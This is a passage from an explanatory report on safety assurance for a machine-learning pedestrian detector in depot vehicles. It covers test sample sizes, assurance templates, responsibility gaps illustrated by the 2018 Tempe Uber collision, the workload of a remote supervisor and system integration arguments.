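A video of one person crossing an aisle may contain 299 frames, but it shows one encounter. Consecutive frames have nearly the same pose, coat, background and light, so a detector that recognises the person in one frame will probably do so in the next. The formula assumes that the results are independent. If ten volunteers each cross the aisle 30 times and the detector's main difficulty is the colour of their coats, the 300 crossings are not much better evidence than ten. The test needs to vary whatever might make the detector fail, including people, clothing, places and days.

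At 0.1 encounters an hour on open routes, one vehicle would need 2,990 hours of driving to collect 299 natural encounters, which is too long to wait. The depot can stage encounters instead, but volunteers who expect a vehicle may stand more upright and look towards it. Before treating staged encounters as representative, the tester should compare them with recordings of real ones.

The contract requires the limits to hold separately in all four conditions. On open routes this takes 4 × 299 = 1,196 encounters. The stricter limit of 1 in 200 near blind corners takes 598 encounters in each condition, or another 2,392. At 200 staged encounters a day, the whole test would last about 18 days, provided that there was enough fog.

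#### Why the share of fog matters

Mixing all the conditions in one test of 299 encounters saves time, but a detector that is over the limit can pass if the mix differs from the depot's. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 10 in fog and 1 in 500 otherwise, and that fog accounts for 10% of winter encounters. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, as in the low-sun example, the miss rate over the winter is 0.0118, or about 1 in 85, which is over the limit. But if only 3 of the 299 test encounters take place in fog, the detector has about a 40% chance of missing nobody. The 95% confidence applies only to a depot where fog makes up about 1% of encounters, as in the test.

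This creates a tension with AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues want verification images to over-represent cases likely to be difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. That helps find weaknesses, but the overall miss rate on those images is not the miss rate in ordinary use. The depot can keep the difficult images as a separate test, or test each condition separately and weight the results by how often that condition occurs.

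### Recording doubts in Adelard's templates

A completed AMLAS pattern gives reasons to believe its claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote Adelard's templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also want the argument to show reasons for disbelief, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

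Their template for a learned sensor draws on two sources of confidence. One is how the supplier developed the sensor, including its algorithm, data, tools and training. The other is how the sensor performs in real and simulated trials. Each source has its own list of defeaters and possible remedies. Trials may leave out critical situations, for example, and tests based on earlier incidents can help. At the depot, the detector module might include these entries:

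| Doubt | What could resolve it | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers may have left out partly hidden people | A second labeller checks a random sample | Resolved: the supplier corrected the labels and retrained the detector before the final test |
| Test volunteers may stand more upright than busy staff | Comparison with recordings of real encounters | Open: the recordings contain few people crouching |
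| Artificial fog may look unlike the depot's fog | Tests on foggy mornings | Open: the vehicles stay parked in fog until the tests are complete |

AMLAS also calls for developers to explain uncertainties, but its patterns have no separate element for an objection. A table like this shows the approver where the supplier still has work to do. It can include only the doubts that the people filling it in think of, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters. They concede that combining doubts into a numerical level of confidence is still a research topic, so people often have to judge whether a doubt still matters.

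Adelard's templates cover more of the system than AMLAS does. They include arguments for the system's safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and later changes. A duty holder could use them to support the requirements that AMLAS assumes are correct. For the detector module alone, AMLAS gives more detailed instructions for each stage of development. The two approaches combine well if the supplier fills in the AMLAS patterns and an independent reviewer then tries to defeat the resulting argument.

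### BSI's worked example for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, the British standards body, applies parts of the specification to a traffic-sign detector. The example shows that an AMLAS argument can fit the specification. It is not independent evidence that AMLAS works, because Hawkins helped to create AMLAS and the example uses the same stop-sign requirements and the same target of 0.90.

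The specification requires developers to tell the engineers of the surrounding system about any conditions in which the AI does not meet its requirements, so that those engineers can add other protection. Hawkins gives the example of software that rejects images that are too dark or noisy and puts the vehicle into a safe state. A similar check would let the depot's vehicle stop when its lens is dirty.

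The example also shows how much judgement the data argument involves. The developers want to use the detector on British roads, but their roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and from a different camera. They argue that the cameras perform comparably, and they remove the signs that do not occur in Britain. This makes the remaining images more relevant, but the data still lacks any British signs that were missing from the German roads. Another requirement is to have equal numbers of every type of sign. The developers have few images of some wildlife warnings, so they merge these into one class. This balances the data, but the detector can no longer tell those warnings apart, and somebody has to confirm that the vehicle does not need to distinguish them.

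To test for fog, the developers add artificial haze to their images. The chosen model scores at least 0.90 until the haze reaches 0.5 on their scale. A driver or depot worker cannot recognise a haze level of 0.5 by looking outside, so engineers would have to translate it into something like visibility in metres for the vehicle. The aim was to match a competent human driver in fog, but the haze score alone does not show how well such a driver would do.

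The wording of requirements needs checking as carefully as the numbers. In BSI's example, when no stop sign is present, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames, but a supplier could read the requirement as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them.

### What published reliability assessments have shown

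Bloomfield and colleagues use a published trial of a traffic-light detector to illustrate what such evidence can support. The system combined YOLOv3, a learned detector, with satellite positioning and a map of where the lights were. It identified every traffic light in the test, so they suggest claiming, with 60% confidence, that it correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria. They call their example claims "rather speculative".

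The modest confidence shows how little a perfect score can prove. By the formula used for the depot's detector, testing 18 independent lights without a miss would be enough to support that claim. Reaching 95% confidence in the same 95% success rate would take 59 lights. Even then, the result would apply to the detector together with its map, so it could not show how well the learned part would do at a temporary light missing from the map. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that the trial gave few details of the conditions, so an approver could not tell whether the result held in low sun or heavy rain.

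Showing that a model meets a very low permitted failure rate takes many independent test examples. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to get more information from each example. They focus on classifiers and estimate the probability that a model misclassifies the next random input. This is the same as Pai's failure probability, the sum of the frequencies of the inputs on which a model fails.

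In their method, engineers first use a collection of data to estimate the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. They then estimate, for each data point, what share of slightly altered versions the model would get wrong. Finally, they weight these local failure rates by the operational profile to calculate an overall rate with a margin of uncertainty. This is like the depot's calculation for fog, but with many small regions of inputs instead of two kinds of weather.

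The local estimates assume that a slightly altered image still shows the same thing. Dong and colleagues support this with earlier research on real image collections, in which half the distance between the closest images of different classes was normally three to seven times the size of the alterations that robustness studies commonly use. They also require the model's answer to be correct, because a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust but wrong whenever the image doesn't show a dog.

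Dong and colleagues apply the method to synthetic and benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Their running example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which a model classifies points in a square and engineers have to give an upper limit on the chance that it misclassifies the next point. The engineers are not told how often points occur in each part of the square, so they have to estimate this from the training data.

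The same difficulty would arise in the depot. If the collected images under-represent fog, the estimated operational profile will too, and adding more altered versions of sunny images will not correct it. The method also assumes that successive inputs are independent, so it does not convert an error rate for single images into a miss rate for encounters. It cannot determine the acceptable failure rate either, which Dong and colleagues obtain from a separate analysis of the system. They say there is no generally accepted practice for setting this limit in systems with learned components.

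### What the approver should check

The AI officer approves the detector module but may not be able to judge the design of the network. Many of the most useful checks do not require that skill:

1. **Find the exact model.** The version number in the final test report should match the one installed on the vehicles, including any compression for the smaller computer.
2. **Ask how many different people appeared in the test.** The answer should also cover how many days and places it involved. A large number of images is no substitute.
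3. **Ask who chose the test images and when.** The developers should not have seen them, and the tester should have fixed the number of encounters and permitted misses beforehand.
4. **Look at every miss.** Two misses that both involve people in wheelchairs matter more than an acceptable average suggests.
5. **Read the open doubts.** Each should have a named owner and a restriction on use if it could affect safety.

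The fourth check may have too little data. If the test includes only 12 encounters with wheelchair users and the detector reports all of them, the depot can say with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than 22% of wheelchair users. To claim the same 1 in 100 limit as for everyone else, the depot would need 299 encounters with wheelchair users and no misses. The AI officer should not treat an absence of recorded misses as sufficient evidence, and can insist on these tests or ask for another safeguard on the routes that wheelchair users take.

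The officer should also be cautious about approving a module just because it follows AMLAS. Researchers have applied the method to a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alert service and medical software, so it can be used in different fields. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case. A supplier can complete every stage and still make a poor argument, for example by giving a weak reason why German images suit British roads.

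Even an excellent detector module does not show that the brakes work, that the limit of 1 in 100 is strict enough, or that a false alarm will not cause a forklift to run into the back of the vehicle. It also provides very little evidence about the people the scanner misses, although the limit has to hold for them. The scanner misses about 1 person in 1,000, so a test of 299 typical encounters has only about a 26% chance of including even one of them.

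## Assigning responsibility when human oversight is light

Suppose a depot vehicle hits one of the few people whom both the scanner and the detector miss, and the remote supervisor did not press the stop button. The depot relies on light human oversight, in which a person can intervene but does not review each decision before it takes effect. Investigators will probably want to speak to the supervisor first, because nobody else was watching. Whether the supervisor should answer for the collision depends on what the depot asked the supervisor to do and whether anyone could have done it. The depot can work out both before the vehicles enter service.

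### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of "responsibility", drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Being causally responsible for a collision means having contributed to it. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, which range from specific tasks, such as cleaning a lens, to a broader duty of care. Legal liability means that a court can make someone pay compensation, order them to do something or punish them.

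Moral responsibility often means deserving blame, but Ryan and colleagues prefer the weaker idea of answerability. People are answerable for an action if others can fairly ask them to justify it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. Some risk remains in any safety-critical system, so a developer who did everything reasonable to reduce it may have a good answer. Safety engineers also try to maintain a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without fear. A data scientist who expects punishment for every person the system fails to detect has a motive not to report a worrying test result.

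Different meanings of responsibility can apply to different parties. The detector can cause a collision, and engineers can give it a task, but nobody can ask it to justify its actions. The duty holder may be answerable for approving a route even if they were not at work on the day of the collision.

### How responsibility goes missing

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which the usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer fit people's sense of justice because nobody has enough control over what the machine does (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). In the depot, the data scientist might test the detector properly and the safety engineer might install it correctly, but the detector could still miss someone for reasons that neither could have foreseen. Proposed legal remedies include making one party liable for another's acts and giving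 AI systems legal personhood. According to *The Start Button Problem*, no solution to the moral side of the gap has won general agreement.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and robot swarms in crisis management, distinguishes four responsibility gaps. In the first three, nobody deserves blame for a harm, nobody can explain the decision behind it, or no public body gives citizens an explanation. In the fourth, the "active responsibility gap", nobody has enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. This gap matters most for an assurance argument because it exists before anyone gets hurt. The depot can close it by changing a design or somebody's job.

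Some philosophers think a responsibility gap can be welcome. Ryan and colleagues cite Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, who note that it can spare individuals unfair blame, and that handing decisions to AI can relieve people of a burden. Ryan and colleagues reply that unclear responsibilities expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes. The case for tolerating gaps is also much weaker for prevention, because leaving nobody responsible for checking the camera lens spares people too little to justify the risk.

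Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people each have some control. Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Some escape blame they deserve, and others are blamed unfairly. If the system fails to detect a person in the depot, a labeller, a data scientist, whoever mounted the camera and whoever chose the route might all have contributed.

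When human oversight is light, the blame for an accident may fall on whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where people attribute an action to someone who had little control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains on its website that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. In healthcare, Ryan and colleagues use the related term "liability sink" for an operator who absorbs the blame for an AI system's output.

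### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to the responsibility gap is that people can take on responsibility before anything happens. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that anyone who takes up a role acquires a duty to guard against the harms that its activities may cause others. If harm follows, that person has to answer for it under what the paper calls "strict moral answerability", which does not depend on first proving fault. The paper claims that this closes the gap but creates an abundance of answerable people instead, which it considers a manageable problem.

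The reply works well for the depot's duty holder, who chooses the routes and speeds, has time to study the evidence and can refuse the detector, but it works badly for the remote supervisor. Signing a job description that includes "prevents collisions" does not help the supervisor react faster, and it could turn the supervisor into a moral crumple zone by agreement. A role should therefore come with the means to carry it out. Making many people answerable also brings back the problem of many hands unless someone records what each person answers for.

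### The York method of drawing responsibility models

Projects often record responsibilities in a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each main task. Ryan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, find such charts too coarse for the supply chain behind a learned component. They draw diagrams of responsibility that can go into the safety case as evidence. Applied to a vehicle that warns its supervisor about people ahead, their method would go roughly as follows:

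1. **List the actors.** These may be people, institutions or AI systems. Here they include the detector, the supervisor, the supplier and the regulator.
2. **List what each actor decides, does or might fail to do.** Each entry states who is responsible for what, and in which sense. The supervisor, for example, has the role of stopping the vehicle after a warning.
3. **Connect them.** Lines show who uses which warning, document or data set, and who is subordinate to whom. Ryan and colleagues recommend always including legal and compliance duties. The result is the initial model, which shows how things ought to work.
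4. **Introduce failures.** Safety engineers already use guidewords such as "late", "missing" and "insufficient" to think of ways a process can fail. In a copy of the model, "warning" becomes "late warning".
5. **Work out how responsibility changes.** With a late warning, the detector becomes a cause of the collision. The supervisor becomes answerable for stopping too late, and may also be legally liable.
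6. **Look for unfair or missing responsibilities.** The supervisor would have to answer for a delay that began in the detector. Engineers can change the design or move the task to someone else, then record the remaining risk in the safety case.

The diagrams may also matter in court. A safety case sets out who has to control which risk, so after an accident lawyers can use it to examine where that control failed. Where liability depends on fault, people who followed recognised good practice can argue that they acted reasonably. Ryan and colleagues caution that there is still little agreement on good practice for machine learning, so developers need a strong record of what they did and why.

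### The Tempe collision

Ryan and colleagues first apply the method to a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's automated system was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

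| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, but the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer, at 39 mph |

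Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the company's main safeguard was Vasquez, but the system did not warn her.

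#### What the operator was doing

The vehicle was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the centre console. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. The case shows that a company should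 not assume a person is watching just because that is their job, although one trip cannot establish how often supervisors catch errors.

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's results and assume ideal sensors, but Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving after the crash. The depot's scanner is a similar safeguard, and having a supervisor in the control room would be a poor reason to remove it.

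#### What the responsibility models added

In their initial model, Ryan and colleagues assigned Uber the tasks of assessing risks, training operators and monitoring their attention. They also assigned the company as a whole a moral obligation to maintain a good safety culture. In the second model, an insufficient risk assessment led to inadequate requirements for the driving system. These contributed to the system's late warning, which left the operator with more to do and less time to do it. The model exposed a risk that the operator would become a liability sink for other people's shortcomings. It also exposed a problem of many hands, because the published accounts identify Uber as an institution but not the individuals who made each decision.

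The diagrams broadly match the accident investigation's findings, except on the regulator. Ryan and colleagues give that role to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, whereas the NTSB listed insufficient oversight by the Arizona Department of Transportation among the contributing factors. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit, before testing, a plan for managing operator inattention, so an engineer who left the state out of a responsibility model would miss an actor that could have demanded such a plan.

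Ryan and colleagues drew these models after the investigators had explained what went wrong. The example shows that the notation can describe a known accident, but not that engineers using it in 2017 would have noticed the danger.

#### How the law treated the people and companies involved

The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regret this, because a trial might have clarified who is liable when such a system fails.

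Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Authorities said she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the vehicle without a second employee.

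The table separates the four meanings of responsibility, mostly following the models by Ryan and colleagues.

| | Contributed to the death? | Role | Legal outcome | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Yes | Drive and warn of collisions | None | No |
| Vasquez | Yes | Watch the road and take over | Guilty plea, probation | Yes |
| Uber | Yes | Assess risks, train and monitor operators | No criminal charge; civil settlement | Yes |
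| Herzberg | Yes | Follow the rules of the road | None | She would have been, had she survived |

The NTSB's statement of probable cause belongs in the first column. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars using its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Vasquez had real control while Herzberg was crossing, provided that Vasquez was watching the road, so she was not an innocent bystander to the machine's decision. But Uber designed a job in which inattention was predictable, and the criminal case ended with a penalty only for her. A fair account has to include both her failure and the company's.

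### A diabetes tool trained on uneven records

The other example from Ryan and colleagues concerns a possible future incident rather than a past one. A tool under development predicts whether someone with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition or event, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A clinician consults it during an appointment as a second opinion. The tool does not recommend treatment, and the clinician can disregard it, but an incorrect low-risk prediction could still contribute to a patient going without treatment.

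The training records included about 20 times as many patients from less deprived backgrounds as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. The tool might therefore make more mistakes about people who already have difficulty getting healthcare.

No one had the job of collecting good training data for the initial model. The developers reused records that clinical staff had entered over many years to care for their patients. No single missed blood test made much difference to the dataset, so it would be hard to hold any one member of staff answerable for the bias. Ryan and colleagues compare this to the philosophical problem of "insignificant hands", where each person's contribution is tiny but the combined effect is large.

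They filled the gap by adding the task of compensating for bias and assigning it to the AI developer. The developer has the skills to estimate missing values and can be held accountable for how well this works. But estimated values cannot fully replace information that nobody recorded, so some bias remains. It may be enough for the developer to reduce this bias as far as possible and disclose what is left.

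The revised model still exposed a risk to the clinician, who would be answerable for a wrong diagnosis and might be legally liable even if the tool's bias contributed to it. Ryan and colleagues argue that the model helps because the clinician can use it to identify which patients' predictions to question. This is useful, but a clinician who knows that a prediction is less reliable still does not know whether the patient's true risk is higher or lower than predicted. A safety case would also need to show that the clinician has other information, such as recent test results, and time in the appointment to consider it. The Ministry of Defence similarly asks teams working on AI that advises an operator to identify alternative sources of information, so that the teams can judge how much the AI influences the decision (paragraph 42).

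Ryan and colleagues report positive early feedback from experts but have not yet tested the method in a formal study with safety practitioners or on a real safety case. They also lack firm criteria for deciding when someone who contributed to a harm is answerable for it. The diagrams are therefore useful for finding questions about responsibility, which people still have to debate.

### Turning responsibility into an argument

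A diagram shows who is supposed to do what. The safety case also needs an argument that they can do it. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, suggests a practical test of human oversight: whether the person "could competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". Cockburn, who works for an engineering consultancy, also wants maps of responsibility to match the technical reality of who can change what. For the depot, the argument might read:

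> Every type of decision that affects safety has a named owner. The owner has the authority to make the decision, the information to make it well, the time to act before harm occurs, and the competence to judge what to do.

Each of the four conditions needs its own evidence, because an owner who lacks any one of them cannot carry out the role.

| Condition | Useful evidence | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
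| Authority | Written power to stop or refuse, and records of people using it | The supervisor has to phone a manager before stopping a vehicle |
| Information | Trials showing that the owner sees what the decision requires | The camera view does not include the floor just in front of the bumper |
| Time | Measured delays during the busiest hour | The depot knows only the average delay over a week |
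| Competence | Results from drills, including unusual situations | Training consists of watching normal operation |

The named owner must also agree to the role. Otherwise, they might first learn of a duty during an accident investigation, without having had a fair chance to say that it was impossible.

#### Defence policy and Article 14 of the AI Act

UK defence policy supports most of this argument. JSP 936 states that the behaviour of a system containing AI is not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder (paragraph 56). The governance chain must identify people responsible for the factors that contribute to an outcome, such as the correctness of training data, and their responsibilities must be clear and agreed (paragraph 57). For every agreed context of use, the project must explain where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and it must check both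 again if the context changes (paragraph 58).

Teams must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI in every mode of operation, partly to ensure there is "no accountability gap" (paragraph 125). The depot has at least three modes: normal driving, waiting for the supervisor, and driving with the detector suspended. An owner may have enough time in one mode but not in another.

These paragraphs do not mention time explicitly, so a team could name a responsible person at every level without measuring whether any of them could act fast enough. But paragraph 125 requires people to remain in control of the system's effects as well as accountable for them, so a reviewer has good grounds to ask for that measurement.

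Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Cockburn notes that the Act also requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support. He adds that the main difficulties of overseeing automation have hardly changed since the 1970s.

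Since the 2026 reform, Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, so the maker of the depot's vehicle would have to follow whatever equivalent the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. A stop button would help satisfy a rule like Article 14, but it would not show that one person can use ten stop buttons in time.

### How busy the remote supervisor is

The depot's supervisor watches ten vehicles. In this invented example, each vehicle sends six alerts an hour, mostly about blocked aisles or misplaced pallets, and the supervisor takes 45 seconds on average to deal with each one. The supervisor therefore handles 60 alerts an hour, which takes 2,700 of the 3,600 seconds available:

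$$\rho = \frac{60 \times 45}{3{,}600} = 0.75$$

A manager might see 75% as a full but reasonable workload. That would be true if the alerts came exactly one minute apart and each took exactly 45 seconds, because the supervisor would finish every alert before the next one arrived. Real alerts come in bunches, and some take much longer than others. A simple queueing model, known as M/M/1, describes one person who handles randomly arriving tasks in order, with handling times that vary according to an exponential distribution. If λ is the arrival rate (one alert every 60 seconds) and μ the handling rate (one every 45 seconds), the average wait before the supervisor opens an alert is

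$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{0.75}{\frac{1}{45} - \frac{1}{60}} = 135 \text{ seconds}$$

The share of alerts that wait longer than 10 seconds is

$$\Pr(\text{wait} > 10) = \rho\, e^{-(\mu-\lambda)\times 10} = 0.75\, e^{-10/180} \approx 0.71$$

About 71% of alerts wait more than 10 seconds. A vehicle that keeps going at 2 metres per second travels 20 metres in 10 seconds and 270 metres during the average wait.

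Waiting times rise sharply as the fleet grows:

| Vehicles | Share of time occupied | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 27 seconds | 33% |
| 10 | 75% | 135 seconds | 71% |
| 12 | 90% | 405 seconds | 88% |
| 14 | 105% | The queue keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Adding two vehicles to the present fleet triples the wait. The purchase therefore changes the conditions under which the supervisor works, though the buyer may be thinking only about transport capacity.

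The model is approximate. If every alert took exactly 45 seconds to handle but alerts still arrived at random, the average wait would halve to 67.5 seconds. A vehicle that stops and waits for a reply may send no further alerts, which would shorten the queue, but drifting fog could trigger alerts from several vehicles at once and lengthen it. None of these corrections brings the delay close to the half-second within which a vehicle must start to brake for a person.

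The depot could put urgent alerts first in the queue, but the supervisor would still have to look up, understand the picture and press the button. A more basic problem is that the vehicle won't send an alert if both the detector and the scanner miss someone. The supervisor would then have to notice the person on one of ten screens while dealing with a pallet on another.

Such an event would also be extremely rare. If the vehicles just meet the limit of one failure to stop per million hours on open routes, and each of the ten runs 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would have one failure in about 25 years, after some six million alerts about other things, whereas Vasquez's attention lapsed within a single trip.

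The depot could test the supervisor by inserting staged hazards into the video. By the formula used for the detector, if the supervisor caught all 59 of 59 independent hazards in time, the depot could claim with 95% confidence that the supervisor catches at least 95% of such hazards. But if the hazards appeared once a shift, the supervisor would learn to look for them, and the result would be weak evidence of how the supervisor would respond to an event that comes once in 25 years. The system argument should therefore not rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision with a person whom the vehicle fails to detect.

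### Who owns the decision to brake

If the supervisor cannot make the decision in time, someone else has to make it beforehand. The detector and scanner trigger the braking, but people decide how they should do so and where it is safe enough to rely on them. The depot can assign these decisions as follows:

| Decision | Owner | When the owner can act |
|---|---|---|
| Let vehicles use a route at a given speed without a person checking each movement | Duty holder | Before the route opens |
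| Set the rules for when a vehicle brakes | Safety engineer | During design, and after each relevant change |
| Offer a version of the detector for use, with a stated miss rate | Lead data scientist | Before installation |
| Suspend the detector because of a reported fault | AI officer | When the report arrives, with the vehicles parked |
| Restart a stopped vehicle | Remote supervisor | After checking the camera view, while the vehicle remains still |

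The duty holder is responsible for the decision to let vehicles run where only automatic braking can prevent a collision. The duty holder has the authority to close a route, has access to the evidence and days to consider it, and can ask the safety engineer to explain anything technical. If a vehicle hits someone both devices missed, the duty holder has to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The safety engineer and the lead data scientist answer for the braking rules and the miss rate. None of them is automatically to blame, because even a system that meets its limits will occasionally fail.

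The written description of the supervisor's role should also state the limits of their duties. The supervisor has to respond to alerts in order of urgency, check that the path is clear before restarting a vehicle, and stop any vehicle they see heading for a person. They do not have to notice every person a vehicle fails to detect. These limits do not excuse a supervisor who sees a person in danger and does nothing, or who spends the shift watching television.

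The supervisor can safely decide when to restart a vehicle only if the vehicle stays still until the supervisor responds. A long queue then causes delays rather than collisions. With an average wait of 135 seconds and 45 seconds of handling, a vehicle that raises six alerts an hour would stand still for 18 minutes of it. Managers may press the supervisor to go faster, and the easiest way to do that is to restart vehicles without looking carefully. The duty holder should therefore also be responsible for the number of vehicles per supervisor, and the supervisor should have the authority to leave vehicles parked when the queue gets too long.

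The depot also needs records that show afterwards what each person was able to do. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, propose audit trails for highly automated systems, similar to aircraft flight recorders, so that investigators can examine failures and assign accountability. They also stress that investigators need witness testimony and human interpretation as well as data. The depot's log should record when each alert arrived, when the supervisor opened it, what the screen showed, how many other alerts were waiting and which button the supervisor pressed. Without the number of waiting alerts, a supervisor who was busy with another vehicle would look the same in the log as one who had ignored the screen.

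## Joining the arguments and deciding whether to accept the system

The detector module and the vehicle module can both be sound while the vehicle is still unsafe, because each module covers one part and some accidents come from the way the parts behave together. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "systemic failure" for a failure that arises from interactions among a system's components or between the system and its surroundings. Such a failure can occur even when every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 among failures of this kind, though a faulty component sometimes triggers such failures.

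The integration argument is the part of the system argument that deals with these interactions. In the depot, the safety engineer drafts it because they know the whole vehicle best, and the duty holder signs it. The safety engineer also owns the vehicle module and works for the manufacturer, so the duty holder's own reviewer should try to find fault with the draft.

### What the integration argument has to show

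| Claim | How it could fail in the depot | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The contract matches the vehicle | The supplier tested the camera at a height of 1.2 metres, but the manufacturer mounted it at 0.9 | A comparison of each contract entry with the delivered vehicle |
| The parts do not interfere | The detector takes computing time that the driving software needs | Tests with the computer under its heaviest load |
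| The design covers shared causes of failure | Fog hides a person from both the camera and the scanner | Tests of both devices together in conditions that are hard for both |
| End-to-end properties hold | Detection and braking are each on time in separate tests but late together | Timed tests of the whole vehicle |

Interference is hard to spot from documents. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that arguments written in isolation may not hold together if one component can use up a resource that another needs. Suppose the detector saves every doubtful image for the supplier to retrain on. At shift change it saves so many that the driving software, which runs on the same computer, reacts late. The supplier and the manufacturer each tested their software running alone on the computer, so neither saw the delay.

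The working group asks for an argument, above the level of the modules, about how the system controls the shared resource and what each component does when that resource runs short. In the depot, the operating system could reserve part of the computer's time for the driving software, which could slow the vehicle whenever a report from the detector is overdue.

Two safeguards can also interfere with each other. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They conclude that engineers have to design layers of protection as a whole. The depot's scanner might brake just as hard for a loose sheet of plastic wrapping, but the contract limits false alarms only from the detector. A false alarm from either device puts a forklift driver following behind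 in the same danger, so the integration argument needs a limit on false alarms from both devices together.

Timing belongs in the integration argument because neither module owner can vouch for the whole half-second before braking starts. According to the working group, statistical estimates of timing may be good enough where an occasional late response is tolerable, but are difficult to defend where a deadline is absolute. The duty holder therefore needs more than an average of 0.4 seconds. The tests should include the busiest aisle and the heaviest computing load, and the report should give the slowest response.

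For larger systems, the working group suggests intermediate integration arguments that join a few related modules. The depot could join the modules for the detector, scanner and brakes under the claim that vehicles stop for people. Other modules would refer only to that claim, so replacing the scanner would not affect them as long as the claim held. An intermediate argument need not correspond to any physical part of the vehicle.

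### How fog can defeat both devices

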